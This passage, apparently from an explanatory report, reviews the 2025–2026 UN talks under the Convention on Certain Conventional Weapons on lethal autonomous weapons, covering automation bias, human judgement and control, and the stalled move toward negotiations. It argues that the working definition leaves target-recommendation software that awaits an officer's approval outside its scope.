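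A United Nations group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has negotiated over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 working draft, *Rolling text*, called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It also asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and understandable interfaces. But it described the weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so it did not cover a queue of recommended targets that waits for an officer's approval.

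Automation bias is also a narrower problem than framing, because it involves an error by the machine. Even if the second officer had a correct label and a sound file, the row would still have changed the verdict, so catching every wrong label would not prevent that effect.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts revised its text on autonomous weapons in 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross praised the July draft for its detailed measures on human judgement and control and for requiring that the weapons be predictable, traceable and explainable. At the September session, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but could accept "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, with Türkiye joining on the understanding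 that the report created no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, while an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that phrases on human control and protection had been removed.

Negotiations did not follow. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the convention's review conference in November, and that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The agreement left open whether the instrument will be binding. If it keeps the 2025 description of the weapons, even a binding instrument would not apply to the software that put the truck in row 3.
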